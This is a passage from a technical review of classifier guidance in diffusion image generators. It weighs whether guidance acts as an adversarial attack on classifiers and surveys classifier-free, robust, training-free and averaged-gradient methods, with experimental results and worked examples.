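| Class-conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Stronger guidance made the class-conditional generator's images more realistic and less varied by these measures, and FID was best at a moderate guidance scale. BigGAN's truncation trick, which draws the random input from a narrower range, has a similar effect. Guidance gave a better FID than BigGAN at any given Inception Score, but BigGAN could reach higher precision.

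At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images from the generator without labels a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. A random image would get about 0.1% on average, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Guidance also worsened FID, from 26.21 to 33.03. In theory, a scale of 1 is right for this generator, because $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$. With perfect models, its results would have matched those of the unguided class-conditional generator, whose FID was 10.94.

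Raising the scale to 10 largely solved the problem. The classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" mostly looked like corgis. Amplifying meaningless noise tenfold would not have produced dogs, so the gradient contained real information about the class. At a scale of 1, however, the classifier's probability greatly overstated how much of that information had reached the image. Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". They based this on sample images and automatic measures rather than human ratings.

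### A small example of exploitation

To see how a classifier can report more than an image contains, add a second number, $x_2$, to the hen-and-duck example. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 for both birds, so it carries no information about the class. Suppose the classifier has nevertheless learned these log-odds for clean images:

$$2x_1+100x_2$$

On ordinary images the mistake is hard to notice. Accuracy drops only from 84.1%, the best possible, to 81.4%.

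Now hold $x_1$ at 0, where the image is equally likely to show a hen or a duck. Guidance favours images for which $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ is large. Writing $u=100x_2$, the likeliest value of $x_2$ solves

$$u=\frac{s}{1+e^u}$$

The left side is the generator's pull back towards ordinary values of $x_2$, and this pull grows with distance. The right side is the classifier's push, which weakens as the classifier becomes more confident. The two balance at $u\approx0.40$ when $s=1$, where the classifier assigns "hen" a probability of 60%, and at $u\approx1.63$ when $s=10$, where it assigns 84%. In both cases the image contains no more "hen" than before, and $x_2$ has moved by less than two standard deviations.

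Plain gradient ascent on the classifier has no pull on the left side. The log-odds rise 50 times as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$, so almost all the movement is in $x_2$. If both start at zero, the classifier reaches 99.99% when $x_2$ is about 0.092 and $x_1$ is only about 0.002. By then $x_2$ is more than nine standard deviations from its mean, a value the generator would practically never produce, and more steps would move it even further away.

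The generator also changes which number contributes most to the log-odds. If both numbers can vary and $s=10$, the most likely image has $x_1\approx1.55$ and $u\approx0.32$. The irrelevant number then contributes about 9% of the log-odds, compared with more than 99.9% under gradient ascent. Small changes to $x_1$ reduce realism only slightly, while the same changes to $x_2$ would reduce it a great deal.

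The result generalises to any number of irrelevant features that are normally distributed and affect the log-odds linearly. The equation becomes $u=sv/(1+e^u)$, where $v$ is the variance these features add to the log-odds on ordinary images. A large $v$ also lowers the classifier's accuracy, so guidance can exploit an accurate classifier relatively little. This is only partly reassuring because real classifiers aren't linear, real generators only approximate the distribution of photographs, and a larger $s$ still increases the exploitation.

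Training on noisy images helps too. At $\alpha_t=0.01$, the noise in $x_2$ has a standard deviation of almost 1, so with a weight of 100 it would randomly shift the log-odds by about 100 in either direction. Training at that noise level would quickly remove the weight. The classifier could keep such a large weight only for the last steps of generation, when almost no noise remains.

Loss of diversity, by contrast, doesn't depend on any mistake. Suppose a perfect classifier has log-odds of $2x_1$ and the sampler draws exactly from $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$. At $s=1$, the sampler reproduces the distribution of real hens, where $x_1$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At $s=10$, the mean rises to about 1.84 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.68, so the images are more clearly hens but resemble each other more.

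### The charge of an adversarial attack

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans wrote that one can interpret guided sampling as "attempting to confuse an image classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack". They were concerned about how researchers measure progress, because FID and the Inception Score both depend on the Inception classifier. The classifier that guides the sampler is a different network, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013. Guidance might therefore raise Inception's confidence without improving the picture.

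Ho and Salimans also suggested a less damaging explanation, that diffusion models guided by a classifier might simply be starting to resemble GANs. GANs also learn from a classifier's gradient and were already known for good FIDs and Inception Scores.

Earlier results make the charge somewhat plausible. Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier produced images with a higher Inception Score than BigGAN's but a far worse FID, and they attributed this to their samples being essentially adversarial examples. Moderate guidance on Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional generator improved both measures, which an attack on class probabilities alone would not be expected to do. But FID can also be manipulated, so this improvement doesn't settle whether guidance attacks the classifier.

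### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans responded by removing the classifier. They trained a single diffusion network with class labels but replaced the label with a blank in some of the training examples, chosen at random. The network thus learned to predict noise both with the condition $c$ and without it. (Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked better than blanking 50%.) During generation, the sampler runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

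$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel with the label and 0.3 without it, then $w=3$ gives $0.5+3\times0.2=1.1$. Setting $w=0$ gives ordinary class-conditional generation.

The idea comes from Bayes' rule, by which a pair of generative models defines an implicit classifier, $p(c\mid x_t)\propto p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$. If the two models' noise predictions are exact, the gradient of this classifier's log-probability is proportional to the difference between them. Ho and Salimans nonetheless argued that their method can't be interpreted as a gradient attack on a classifier, because the formula contains no classifier gradient and the network's predictions generally aren't the gradient of any function. A gradient gives the slope of a function, so the changes it implies around any closed loop must add up to zero, but an unconstrained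 network's outputs need not meet this condition.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the network's errors. With perfect predictions, the difference would be exactly the gradient of the implicit classifier, and better training should bring the two closer. The first argument is stronger, because the sampler never uses a network trained to classify images and so can't exploit the quirks that such training produces.

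On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, classifier-free guidance produced a trade-off much like that of classifier guidance:

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The best FID, 2.43, beat Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97 at the same image size. The 2.43 result used 256 steps, each of which runs the diffusion network twice. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans considered the fair comparison on speed, the best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

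The results show that a generator can score very well on both measures without following a classifier's gradient. A high Inception Score therefore does not prove an attack on the classifier. At $w=4$ the score exceeded the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for ImageNet training photographs, although the two figures come from different experiments. Strong guidance seems to make images unusually typical of their class, which raises the Inception Score. Many of the strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours.

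But the results don't rule out adversarial effects in classifier guidance. Two methods can get similar scores for different reasons, and part of one method's gain might still come from fooling Inception. Ho and Salimans did not ask people to rate the images, and both of their measures depend on Inception, the network whose reliability was in question.

### Asking people instead

Nichol and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They generated images from text prompts with the same diffusion model, guided either by their noise-trained CLIP or by the classifier-free method. They then used a different, public CLIP model to score how well each image matched its prompt. At a given FID, CLIP guidance raised this score much more than classifier-free guidance did. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding "adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" instead of matching the prompts better.

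To check, they asked people to choose between pairs of images, using the scale that people had liked best for each method. They collected 1,000 comparisons for realism and 1,000 for match to the caption, and converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

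These ratings imply that people would prefer a classifier-free image to a CLIP-guided one about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for matching the caption. The CLIP score had therefore ranked the two methods in the wrong order. CLIP guidance was still better than no guidance, as people would prefer its images to unguided ones about 69% of the time for matching the caption, though only 52% for realism.

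The experiment supports a moderate version of the charge, in which guidance brings a real improvement but the scoring model exaggerates it. It doesn't show what causes the exaggeration. The two CLIP models had the same training objective and some of the same training data, so they could share a vulnerability to meaningless patterns, but they could equally share a preference for visible features that people don't consider part of a good match. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to examine what in the images raised the score. The experiment also used CLIP and text prompts, so it doesn't show how much of Dhariwal and Nichol's improvement on ImageNet was real.

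### What happens when the gradient is scaled up

*Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined the guidance gradient on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, for which the true gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$ can be calculated. With an ordinary classifier, the combined gradient was off by about 0.2 on average. Using a separate diffusion model for each class reduced the error to 0.06, while scaling up the classifier's gradient increased it to about 2.7.

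That last comparison is somewhat unfair to scaling, because the true gradient corresponds to a scale of 1, so even a perfect classifier would appear wrong after scaling. A more telling result is that a classifier's cross-entropy loss kept falling during training while the error in its gradient grew. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's argument that two networks with nearly identical losses can have very different gradients. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, later constructed classifiers whose probabilities approach the true ones while the error in their gradients grows without limit.

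On CIFAR-10, Chao and colleagues compared unscaled guidance, scaled guidance and a new classifier that they had also trained to match the true gradient:

| Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Precision within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 4.10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Scaled | 12.48 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| New training loss, unscaled | 2.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The new loss gave the best FID and kept the images varied. Scaling was still best at producing images that resembled real ones of the requested class, which was Dhariwal and Nichol's reason for introducing it.

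Chao and colleagues also corrected the mathematical justification for scaling. Dhariwal and Nichol had described a scaled gradient as the gradient of a sharper classifier, $\frac1Z p(y\mid x)^s$, with $Z$ a constant. But in general no single constant makes these values sum to 1 for every image. With two classes and $s=2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 each, which sum to 0.5. A properly normalised classifier needs a $Z$ that varies with the image, which adds another term to the gradient.

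Kawar and colleagues say this result shows that scaled guidance doesn't generally correspond to a valid probability density, which is a broader claim than Chao and colleagues proved. The product $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ can still be normalised into a distribution over images, because $p(y\mid x)^s$ is never greater than 1.

However, *REPA-G* (2026) notes that classifier guidance in general doesn't sample exactly from that distribution. The sampler sharpens the class probabilities separately at every noise level, which gives different distributions from sharpening them once for clean images and then adding noise. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves the corresponding result for classifier-free guidance with two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise and one that doesn't.

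The theory of classifier-free guidance is still incomplete, but *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified case exactly. It models the images of one class as several Gaussian clusters at equal distances from a common centre, and the unconditional model as a single Gaussian at that centre, with the same spread as one cluster. In this case, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster from the centre and concentrates the samples around the image that the sampler would make from a starting noise of all zeros. The paper proves that this concentration has a limit, and reports that both effects were observed in large image generators. Classifier-free guidance uses no separate classifier, so fooling one can't explain this loss of variety.

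### Reasons to keep a separate classifier

Despite these problems, a separate classifier lets a developer add a new condition without retraining the generator. Chao and colleagues point out that changing the conditions of a class-conditional generator can require retraining it, and Sahu and colleagues make the same case, citing the resources retraining requires. For Dhariwal and Nichol's models at 256 by 256 pixels, training the generator took 916 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, while training the classifier took 46. In a smaller run, cutting the classifier's training from 46 days to 14 worsened FID only from 6.49 to 6.68. Classifier guidance can also generate images faster, because classifier-free guidance runs the large diffusion network twice at each step.

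Dhariwal and Nichol suggested training generators on large unlabelled collections and adding a classifier later. In their experiments, a generator trained without labels reached an FID of 12.00 with strong guidance, close to the unguided class-conditional generator's 10.94, but its recall was much lower. *REPA-G* extends the idea beyond classes by steering a generator towards the visual features of a chosen image.

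Classifiers can also be combined. If two labels are independent given the image, their guidance signals simply add:

$$\nabla\log p(y_1,y_2\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(y_1\mid x_t)+\nabla\log p(y_2\mid x_t)$$

A developer could add the gradients of a "hen" classifier and a "snow" classifier to get a hen in the snow, even if neither network was trained on the combination. This works best with separate yes-or-no classifiers. In a single softmax, the probabilities of "hen" and "duck" can't add up to more than 100%, so guiding the image towards both at once levels off at 50% each.

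The same flexibility can undo the effect of filtering a generator's training data. Nichol and colleagues removed images of people, and some violent images and hate symbols, from the training data of the small model they released. When they guided it with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

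## 2022 to 2026: making guidance gradients reliable

Ho and Salimans responded to doubts about the guidance classifier by removing it. Other researchers kept the classifier and tried to make its gradients more reliable, either by training it differently or by changing how the sampler uses an ordinary classifier.

### Adversarial training on noisy images

Kawar and colleagues added adversarial training to Dhariwal and Nichol's time-dependent classifier. They hoped that the perceptually aligned gradients of a robust classifier would push a half-finished image towards visible features of its class. Their training procedure for each image was:

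1. Choose a noise level at random and mix in that much Gaussian noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.
4. Train the classifier on the result, with the correct label.

Stopping each attack once it fools the classifier makes the training gradually harder. A new classifier gets most noisy images wrong without any attack, so at first it trains mostly on unattacked images. As it improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it. Without early stopping, full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier at the start.

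The budget is so small that, spread evenly over a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, it changes each value by less than one brightness level. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a norm of about 22 on an image of that size, or 44 times the budget. But unlike the noise, which points in a random direction, the attack searches for the direction that most raises the classifier's loss.

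Kawar and colleagues used the robust classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional ImageNet generator and compared it with the original classifier. They ran each classifier at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID:

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

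Ordinary guidance had already lowered FID by 2.94, and the robust classifier lowered it by only another 0.12. Precision rose and recall fell, which is also what happens when one simply turns up the guidance scale. A fairer comparison holds the scale fixed:

| Scale | Ordinary: precision / recall | Robust: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
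| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

At a guidance scale of 0.5 the two classifiers perform almost equally, but the robust one does better under stronger guidance. Both can reach a precision of 0.86, the ordinary classifier at a scale of 4 with a recall of 0.37 and the robust one at a scale of 2 with a recall of 0.47. So the robust classifier kept more variety at the same realism, which the small difference in FID doesn't reflect.

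People also preferred the robust classifier's images, though not by much. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images, each with the same class and starting noise, and asked which image was more realistic and fitted the class name better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. The robust classifier's image won a majority in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The survey used a guidance scale of 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so some of the preference may be for stronger guidance. In a few cases the ordinary classifier's images were better, mostly in lighting, colour saturation and focus.

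Kawar and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, for which they trained both classifiers themselves with the same architecture. The best FIDs were 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the robust one, compared with 7.67 without guidance. The experiment adds little because guidance had almost nothing to improve.

Kawar and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for robust guidance. Srinivas and Fleuret had proved that one can change a classifier's logit gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss, and Kawar's group argued that adversarial training prevents this because the attack depends on the gradients. But the manipulation in that proof leaves the gradient of the log-probability unchanged, so it affects neither the guidance signal nor a PGD attack on the loss. The argument therefore fails for this manipulation, and the case for robust guidance rests on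 the experiments.

Those experiments also bear on Ho and Salimans's charge that guidance resembles an adversarial attack. If ordinary guidance had improved FID mostly by fooling the Inception network, a classifier with cleaner gradients would probably have lost much of that improvement, but it lost none. This evidence is only indirect, because Santurkar and colleagues' images came from a robust classifier and still got a suspiciously high Inception Score.

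### Guidance from ready-made classifiers

Training a new classifier for every generator and noise schedule is expensive. In training-free guidance, a developer uses an off-the-shelf classifier that has only ever seen clean images. At each step the sampler first estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, using the generator's own noise prediction:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

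The classifier scores this predicted clean image, and the sampler computes the gradient of the score with respect to $x_t$. This requires backpropagating through both the classifier and the diffusion network, which takes much more memory than ordinary classifier guidance.

Training-free guidance is an approximation. Many different clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, and $\hat x_0$ estimates their average. Exact guidance would use the average of the classifier's probabilities over those images, but training-free guidance uses the probability for the average image. In the earlier example, a number $x_1$ separates hens from ducks, with log-odds of $2x_1$. If $x_1$ is equally likely to be 2 or −1, the probabilities of "hen" are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. The average value of $x_1$ is 0.5, which gives a probability of 73%. Early in generation, when almost any image is still possible,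 the average image is also a blur unlike anything in the classifier's training set.

It can work surprisingly well all the same. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, guided Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet generator with a standard ResNet. With the noisy image as the classifier's input, FID was 8.61, and with the predicted clean image it was 7.17. Dhariwal and Nichol's own noise-trained classifier gave 8.27. (These values come from 10,000 images each, so they are not comparable with Kawar and colleagues'.)

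Ma, Wang and colleagues attributed the ResNet's lead to calibration, which measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated in the last 50 of the 250 steps, when little noise remains, but worse before that. Using the ResNet for the early steps and the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 lowered FID to 6.94.

Smoothing the ResNet without retraining it gave a larger improvement. The smoothed network replaces each ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, with the Softplus function, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, whose slope rises gradually. With $\beta=3$, FID fell from 7.17 to 6.61, and with further changes to the guidance it reached 5.19. These gains are hard to interpret from FID alone. FID is computed with Inception, which is an ordinary ImageNet classifier like the ResNet, so adversarial patterns could transfer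 from one to the other. FID also doesn't measure whether each image shows the class that the user asked for.

### Low loss without the right image

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, showed that training-free guidance can reach a low classifier loss without producing the requested object. They used a ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet generator towards "indigo bird" and recorded the classifier's loss at every step. The loss fluctuated while the image was mostly noise, then dropped quickly. It became low both in a run that produced the bird and in one that didn't, so a developer watching only the loss could not have told which run had failed.

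They explain this by treating each guided step as a step of gradient descent on the classifier's loss. They prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the loss must fall once the denoising steps become small. The proof does not cover what the image shows. If a meaningless pattern lowers the loss fastest, the sampler will add some of it, depending on how much the generator removes.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues had already reported an extreme case in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). To show which features a classifier relies on, they tried to make the smallest realistic change to a photograph that would change its predicted class. They added noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, then denoised it with guidance towards the new class. When an ordinary Swin transformer supplied the guidance, a picture of a ladybug hardly changed,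 but the transformer classified it as a weevil with 99% confidence. Applying the classifier to the predicted clean image didn't prevent this.

That is an adversarial perturbation produced through a diffusion model, so the model's tendency to generate realistic pictures doesn't always remove such patterns. But the set-up favoured small changes, because Augustin and colleagues also penalised distance from the original photograph. Guidance that starts from pure noise has no such penalty and has more opportunity to change the picture visibly.

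### How noise smooths a classifier

Shen and colleagues argued that a noise-trained classifier is less prone to this problem because noise smooths its loss. Suppose a loss $\ell$ never exceeds $C$ in absolute value but may otherwise be as irregular as one likes. Averaging it over Gaussian noise gives a new function:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

The slope of this averaged loss in any direction $u$ of length 1 has an upper limit:

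$$u^\top\nabla\hat\ell(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,u^\top\epsilon\big]\le\frac C\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,|u^\top\epsilon|=C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

The last step works because $u^\top\epsilon$ is a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The averaged loss is therefore $K$-Lipschitz with $K=C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, meaning that its value changes by at most $K$ times the distance the input moves. Randomised smoothing relies on the same effect.

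For $C=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the limit is about 0.80, so an attacker who wants to change the averaged loss by 0.5 must move the image by an $L_2$ distance of at least 0.63. The limit rises to 7.98 at $\sigma=0.1$, where a distance of 0.063 might be enough, and to 79.8 at $\sigma=0.01$, where 0.0063 might be enough. The protection shrinks in proportion to the noise and vanishes in the last denoising steps, when the sampler settles the fine detail and a pixel-level pattern is most likely to survive.

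The limit is also fairly loose for images. Even at $\sigma=1$, it allows the loss to change by 1 when the image moves by 1.25, which is about 1.4 brightness levels per value when spread evenly over a 128-by-128 colour image with values from 0 to 1. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a real guidance classifier, because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and training a network on noisy images pushes it towards an average over noise but doesn't make it compute that average exactly.

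To support the theory, Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a generator. The noise-trained classifier produced images that resembled the requested bird, but the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 did not. An adversarially trained classifier produced clearer images than the noise-trained one, which suggests that training with noise provides only part of the protection that adversarial training does.

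### Averaging the gradient

Shen and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over ten random transformations of the predicted clean image, such as shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out a patch. A pattern that lowers the loss only at one exact position then contributes little, much as in DeepDream. With this change, the ResNet-50's gradient pictures began to show the colour and shape of the bird. Shen and colleagues point out that averaging over added noise instead would take an impractical number of copies, because an image has so many dimensions. The ten transformations raised the time per step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the classifier is small compared with the generator.

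One can also average the gradient over time. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured how much a classifier's gradient changes between neighbouring noise levels. They trained a small network to recognise the attribute "female" in face photographs. Its accuracy on noisy inputs fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps. Giving it the predicted clean image instead restored most of the accuracy, but its gradient still changed direction much more from step to step than that of a noise-trained classifier.

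To steady it, Vaeth and colleagues used an exponential moving average of the gradients $g_t$:

$$\nu_{\text{new}}=0.99\,\nu_{\text{old}}+0.01\,g_t$$

Each new gradient gets a weight of 1% in the average, so components that keep changing sign largely cancel. The average starts at zero, and after ten steps the first ten gradients have a combined weight of less than 10%. Vaeth and colleagues deliberately kept this slow start because the first predictions of the clean image are unreliable.

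Without any stabilisation, guidance on the noisy images produced no usable pictures. With the predicted clean image and the moving average, the FID measured against real images of the target class (class FID) was 13.9, better than with the noise-trained classifier. On a synthetic set of sports balls, guidance towards baseballs lowered class FID from 155 to 18.5. On larger portraits, the classifier used for guidance labelled more than 99% of the finished images female, but its own labels can't show whether it was fooled. The 7.5-point improvement in class FID there is better evidence. Averaging over time removes only errors that vary from step to step, so it would not remove an adversarial direction that stayed the same throughout.

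### Step sizes and time travel

Shen and colleagues' second remedy was to control the step size. Guidance can fail simply because the sampler runs out of steps before the image has changed enough. They used a version of the Polyak step size, a rule from optimisation theory, which replaces the fixed step $\eta g_t$ with

$$\eta\,\frac{\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t$$

The length of this step is $\eta\|\epsilon_\theta\|/\|g_t\|$, so the sampler takes a longer step where the gradient is weaker. In one test, the goal was to produce faces turned to the left from a generator whose faces mostly turned right. FreeDoM, an earlier training-free method, couldn't turn them within 50 steps, but it succeeded with the new step size. However, the rule amplifies any weak gradient, whether it is useful or meaningless.

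In time travel, the sampler takes a guided step, adds enough noise to return to the previous noise level, and repeats the step before going on. The fresh noise is meant to wash out errors that guidance has introduced. Shen and colleagues' justification is that adding noise makes two images harder to tell apart. For two images a distance $d$ apart and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is

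$$1-2Q\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(r)$ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $r$. Total variation runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. With $\sigma=1$ and $d=1$ it is 0.38, so the noise hides most of the difference. With $d=10$ it is above 0.999999, and two different photographs are usually much further apart than that. Shen and colleagues prove that each repetition brings the sampler closer to the correct distribution, up to a discretisation error, but for vectors as large as images the guaranteed improvement is practically zero. If time travel helps, this theorem doesn't explain why.

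Ma, Wang and colleagues found that repeating each guided step barely helped with their ResNet. FID was 7.17 when they performed each step once, 7.06 when they performed it twice and 7.14 when they performed it three times, while computing time rose from 14.1 to 18 hours.

Shen and colleagues tested augmentation and the new step size together, on top of FreeDoM. On a face generator, they guided images towards 1,000 segmentation maps, 1,000 sketches and 1,000 text descriptions. None of the methods repeated any steps in this test, so time travel played no part. "Distance" measures how far the result was from the request, and lower is better in every column:

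| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The images improved on both measures, which is encouraging because an optimiser that merely exploited the guidance network would probably lower the distance without improving FID. On ImageNet with text prompts, the remedies raised the CLIP score from 25.9 to 27.7. Shen and colleagues computed this score with a larger CLIP model than the one that guided the images, to avoid rewarding adversarial results. That is a weak safeguard, because in Nichol and colleagues' experiment a second CLIP model had ranked two guidance methods in the opposite order from people.

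It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better gradients. Shen and colleagues applied the step-size rule, without augmentation, to a generator of human movements. The guidance came from a simple formula for the distance to a target point, so there was no guidance network to fool. For "jogging", the error in reaching the target still fell from 34.95 with FreeDoM to 2.93. Part of the gain on images may likewise come from faster optimisation rather than fewer adversarial patterns. Shen and colleagues concluded that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

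### Can a ready-made robust classifier guide a diffusion model?

Kawar and colleagues wrote that using an existing adversarially trained classifier without further training "would not fit our purpose", because the classifier has to work on mixtures of image and noise and has to know the noise level. In the same year, Augustin and colleagues used such a classifier and avoided both problems by giving it the predicted clean image.

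A ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks under several norms guided a diffusion model trained without class labels, so the class information could come only from the classifier. With this guidance, the diffusion model turned a ladybug into a realistic weevil and one species of butterfly into another. An ordinary Swin transformer had produced hardly any visible change in the same procedure.

Augustin and colleagues then used the robust classifier to correct the ordinary one's guidance. At each step, they measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients. If it exceeded a set limit, they used the direction closest to the robust gradient that was within that limit of the ordinary one. Any such direction still raises the ordinary classifier's score, as long as the limit is below 90 degrees and the step is small. The edits became realistic, and the Swin transformer still classified the edited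 image as a weevil with 99% confidence.

Later tests indicate that much of the method's effect came from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that the ordinary and robust classifiers' gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of the pairs measured while editing 100 images. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) replaced the ordinary classifier with a random one, whose gradients are meaningless, and the method still made meaningful edits. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to explain the ordinary classifier, because the edited image mostly shows what the robust one has learned. The result is still encouraging for guidance, since it shows that a ready-made robust classifier can steer a diffusion model even when combined with a classifier that provides no useful gradients.

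These experiments edited photographs from the halfway point, where much of the original layout remains. There is less evidence for generation from pure noise. Wang's bachelor's thesis, *Classifier-free Diffusion Guidance with a Robust Energy-Based Classifier* (2024), reports that ready-made robust classifiers successfully guided a CIFAR-10 generator, and that the more robust ones led to fewer malformed images. Kawar and colleagues' denial was therefore too strong, although no study here compared their noise-trained classifier with a ready-made robust one on the same ImageNet generator.

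### Correcting the generator's own errors

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to steer an image towards images that will end up looking real, rather than towards a class. The generator is a flow-matching model, which moves an image from noise to picture along a learned path without adding fresh noise, so it can also run backwards.

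Bojan and colleagues ran an image-generating model backwards on real photographs and saved the half-finished images along the way. If the model is exactly reversible, running it forwards from any of these images recovers the original photograph, whereas half-finished images that start from random noise lead to the model's usual, slightly flawed pictures. The researchers trained a time-dependent classifier to tell the two kinds of half-finished image apart, then used its gradient during generation to nudge each image towards the kind that came from photographs.

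They trained the classifier with PGD attacks, citing Kawar and colleagues, and added a second term to the loss. For this term they put a little noise on an image from a backward path and rewarded the classifier if its gradient pointed back to the original. As an alternative they trained a score model, a network that learns this denoising direction directly and involves no classifier. On CIFAR-10, with one of their two base generators, the results were:

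| Correction | Network evaluations per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.34 |
| Robust classifier, 1 correction | 42 | 3.57 |
| Robust classifier, 5 corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| Score model, 1 correction | 41 | 3.45 |
| Score model, 11 corrections | 51 | 3.37 |

One classifier correction required two extra evaluations and gave most of the available gain. Most images hardly changed, but a few outliers changed a lot. When Bojan and colleagues left out adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections helped only erratically. Without the second loss term, the gradients were too small for extra corrections to help.

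The score model still did slightly better, although it was not trained on generated images. Its lead was wider with the other base generator, at 3.38 against 3.62. Bojan and colleagues therefore used only the score model in their larger experiment on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, where it lowered FID from 17.99 to 15.53.

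## 2018 to 2026: generated images as tests of classifiers

Standard robustness tests such as AutoAttack only measure how a classifier handles small variations on a photograph. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed testing classifiers on any image that people can label, wherever it came from.

### Changes that a small budget leaves out

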